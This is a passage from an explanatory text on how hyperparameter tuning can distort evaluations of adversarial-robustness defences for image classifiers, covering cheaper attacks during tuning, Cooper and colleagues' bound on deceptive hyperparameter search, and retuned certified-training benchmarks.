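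On ImageNet, the errors after low-compute and full training had a correlation above 95%. On the two smaller tasks, the correlation for five or ten steps was always above 80% and usually above 90%. FGSM was less reliable, with a correlation as low as 53% for the error under larger attacks. FGSM reduced training time by a median of 54%, compared with 42% for five steps and 28% for ten.

FGSM is weak here because models trained with it can suddenly lose their robustness partway through training. A search that relies on it may therefore reject settings that would work well with 20 steps. Even a high correlation can mislead if it comes mainly from a few disastrous settings that rank last under every method. The evaluator can guard against this by retraining the most promising settings in full, but this won't recover a good setting that the faster method has already rejected.

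Mendes and colleagues used a search program that chose between full adversarial training and a version that needs less compute. The program could already save time by training for fewer epochs. With the lower-compute version as a second option, it found equally good settings up to 2.1 times as fast on the house-number task and 1.28 times as fast on ImageNet.

A hyperparameter search that trains each model for fewer epochs favours settings that learn quickly. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a small weight decay made models learn faster but lose robustness later through overfitting. The larger value they tested gave a more robust model in the end, but a search based on short runs might have discarded it.

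A weaker attack can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong setting. Pang and colleagues tested a version of adversarial training that uses milder attacks early on. In one configuration, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell only from 53.6% to 53.2%. An evaluator who used only that attack would recommend the change, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to 46.0%.

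Tuning on an easier data set is even riskier. Duesterwald and colleagues varied two hyperparameters, the strength of the attack used in training and the share of training examples it altered. The most robust settings differed between handwritten digits and house numbers, and for house numbers, robustness peaked at several separate settings with poor ones between them.

### How the evaluator's own search can mislead

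An evaluator can run every trial honestly and still reach a conclusion that depends on the search space. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a well-known 2017 experiment. In that experiment, Wilson and colleagues compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, by training the image network VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They searched over learning rates but left the other settings of one optimiser, Adam, at their defaults. Adam did worse than two simpler methods, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and heavy ball, which adds momentum to SGD.

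Cooper and colleagues repeated the search but also tuned Adam's constant $\epsilon$, and the difference disappeared. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of that weight's gradients plus $\epsilon$, which is normally $10^{-8}$. If $\epsilon$ is enormous, the divisor is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like heavy ball. The first search had excluded such large values. A significance test would not have revealed the problem, because the results within each search were consistent.

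The size of the search also affects the result. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) cites work in which the ranking of optimisers changes with the tuning budget. A robustness evaluation has two search spaces, one for the defence's settings and one for the attacker's, and each has its own budget. A defence will look good if the evaluator searches widely in the first and narrowly in the second.

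Cooper and colleagues model the worst case as a demon who picks the search space, runs as many searches as a time limit allows, and shows the reader only the convenient results. A method of drawing conclusions is safe if the demon cannot reliably use it to support both a claim and its opposite within that limit.

They prove that a modified random search has this property. The evaluator runs $R$ groups of $K$ random trials and accepts a conclusion only if all the groups support it. The search is safe if

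$$R\ge\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

Here $t$ is the demon's budget, measured as the expected number of trials. The demon may choose the distribution from which the search draws its hyperparameter values, but no set of values may be more than $e^\gamma$ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another.

To see why this works, let $Q$ be the highest probability, under any permitted distribution, that one group supports the claim, and $Q'$ the highest probability that one group supports its opposite. No group can support both, and switching distributions changes the probability of any result of $K$ trials by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma K}$. It follows that

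$$Q+Q'\le\frac{2}{1+e^{-\gamma K}}$$

so $Q$ and $Q'$ cannot both be close to 1. The demon needs an average of $KR/Q^R$ trials to get $R$ groups that all support the claim, and this number grows exponentially with $R$ unless $Q$ is 1. With enough groups, at least one of the two conclusions is out of reach. The published proof contains a slip, since it uses $1/(1+x)\le e^{-x}$, which is false for positive $x$. Replacing $e^{-x}$ with $2^{-x}$, which is valid for $x$ between 0 and 1, repairs the proof and leaves the bound unchanged.

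Suppose the demon can run 100,000 trials and each group has 10. If only one distribution is permitted, $\gamma=0$ and the evaluator needs 100 groups, or 1,000 trials. If probabilities may differ by a factor of 1.25, the evaluator needs 3,060 trials. If they may differ by a factor of $e$, the evaluator needs about 148,000, which is more than the demon can run.

The theorem does not cover the VGG16 example that motivated it, because a search that fixes $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$ never draws the large values the other search relies on, which makes $\gamma$ infinite. The evaluator still has to choose a sensible range first. Cooper and colleagues advise widening the range until performance starts to get worse, which led them to values of $\epsilon$ between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$.

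Their experiment also relaxes the rule. They ran 200 trials per optimiser, repeatedly drew 11 results at random, and took a majority verdict each time. SGD did not outperform Adam in 78.8% of the 10,000 verdicts. That is enough for a reader who requires 75% agreement, but not 80%. The theorem doesn't apply to this version, because the draws reuse the same trials and the verdicts need not be unanimous.

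Even the strict version guarantees only that the demon cannot prove both a conclusion and its negation. The conclusion it reaches may still be false. If masked gradients disable the attack used in every trial, the groups will all indicate that the defence is robust, whether or not it is.

### Reported gains that shrank under equal tuning

Researchers proposing a new defence have an incentive to tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Pang and colleagues found that published versions of adversarial training differed in basic settings, and that a small change in weight decay could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7 percentage points. Earlier benchmarks had shown that stopping plain adversarial training early matched the gains of almost all the proposed improvements.

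Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, report a similar pattern in certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove its predictions robust. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network. Later methods loosen or refine these ranges, often by combining them with attacks. Mao and colleagues put six methods into one code base and tuned them all systematically. These are the percentages of images with certified correct predictions, as originally published and after retuning:

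| Method | MNIST, published | MNIST, retuned | TinyImageNet, published | TinyImageNet, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.10 | 93.80 | 17.87 | 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 92.98 | 93.90 | 17.93 | 22.14 |
| SABR | 93.40 | 93.68 | 20.46 | 20.96 |
| TAPS | 93.62 | 93.95 | 20.82 | 21.58 |
| STAPS | 93.51 | 93.64 | 22.16 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 93.62 | 93.90 | 26.09 | 27.73 |

On MNIST, where the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, the best method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points, and IBP overtook two of its successors. The lead averaged only 0.08 points over three random seeds, less than the variation between seeds. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP overtook SABR.

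Most of the reported progress was real for small attacks, but little of it remained for large ones. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points with an attack limit of 2/255, and from 0.47 to 0.13 points with a limit of 8/255.

Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in earlier code, and they warn that nobody can fully separate the effect of these corrections from that of tuning. For IBP on MNIST, the corrected code with the old settings certified 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so most of the total gain came from tuning. They used the validation images both to tune one of the penalties and to certify the final models, which probably makes all the retuned figures slightly too high.

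Tuning all methods equally still requires a decision about what to tune for. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 with the 2/255 limit, CROWN-IBP's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 71.5% to 67.6%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave each method the same search budget and looked for its Pareto front, the settings where neither accuracy on unaltered images nor certified accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. They found that recent advances were smaller than reported, especially for large attacks. Of the two leading methods, SABR generally did better where accuracy on unaltered images was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates.

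To make the search feasible, Kaulen and colleagues used a quick but incomplete verifier for each candidate and saved thorough verification for the end. Mao and colleagues found that certifying an IBP model on CIFAR-10 took about ten times as long as training it. But a quick verifier can reverse the ranking of two methods. One quick verifier certified 54.6% of images for IBP and 23.3% for MTL-IBP, while a thorough verifier certified 56.0% and 64.4%. Kaulen and colleagues avoided this problem by searching each method separately, but a search that uses a quick verifier may still select settings that are easy to verify over settings that are more robust.

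### Is joint evaluation too costly or too pessimistic?

Testing every hyperparameter setting against every attack takes too much compute for the largest models. Their owners can still measure the worst case at a fixed setting, provided they label it that way, and run the full set of tests on a smaller model. Results from the smaller model may show that it matters whether hyperparameters are tuned before or after the attack is chosen, but they cannot establish how much it matters at full scale.

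Most practical questions need less than the full table. An organisation that wants to know whether its finished filter resists test-time attacks needs only 60 attack runs, one for each attack configuration. Testing a claim about the learner may also take only a modest number of hyperparameter settings if few hyperparameters matter. In the two-hyperparameter search by Duesterwald and colleagues, robustness hardly improved after about 50 settings.

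Joint evaluation isn't always more pessimistic than separate evaluation, as the example of the mail provider with good trusted data shows. It becomes pessimistic when the evaluator assumes the attacker knows things no real attacker would know, and the first step of the protocol makes that assumption visible.

A setting chosen only for its worst case may perform badly when there is no attack. Duesterwald and colleagues therefore limited how much accuracy a model could lose on unaltered images. Without a limit, their most robust model for house numbers had 40.0% accuracy under attack and 70.9% on unaltered images. When they allowed a loss of at most 14 points compared with ordinary training, the search found a model with 38.3% accuracy under attack and 85.6% on unaltered images.

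A published table also lets readers replace the evaluator's assumptions with their own. For example, a mail provider that can rule out attack 2 can delete that column, which improves its guarantee with the strong penalty from 30% to 18%.
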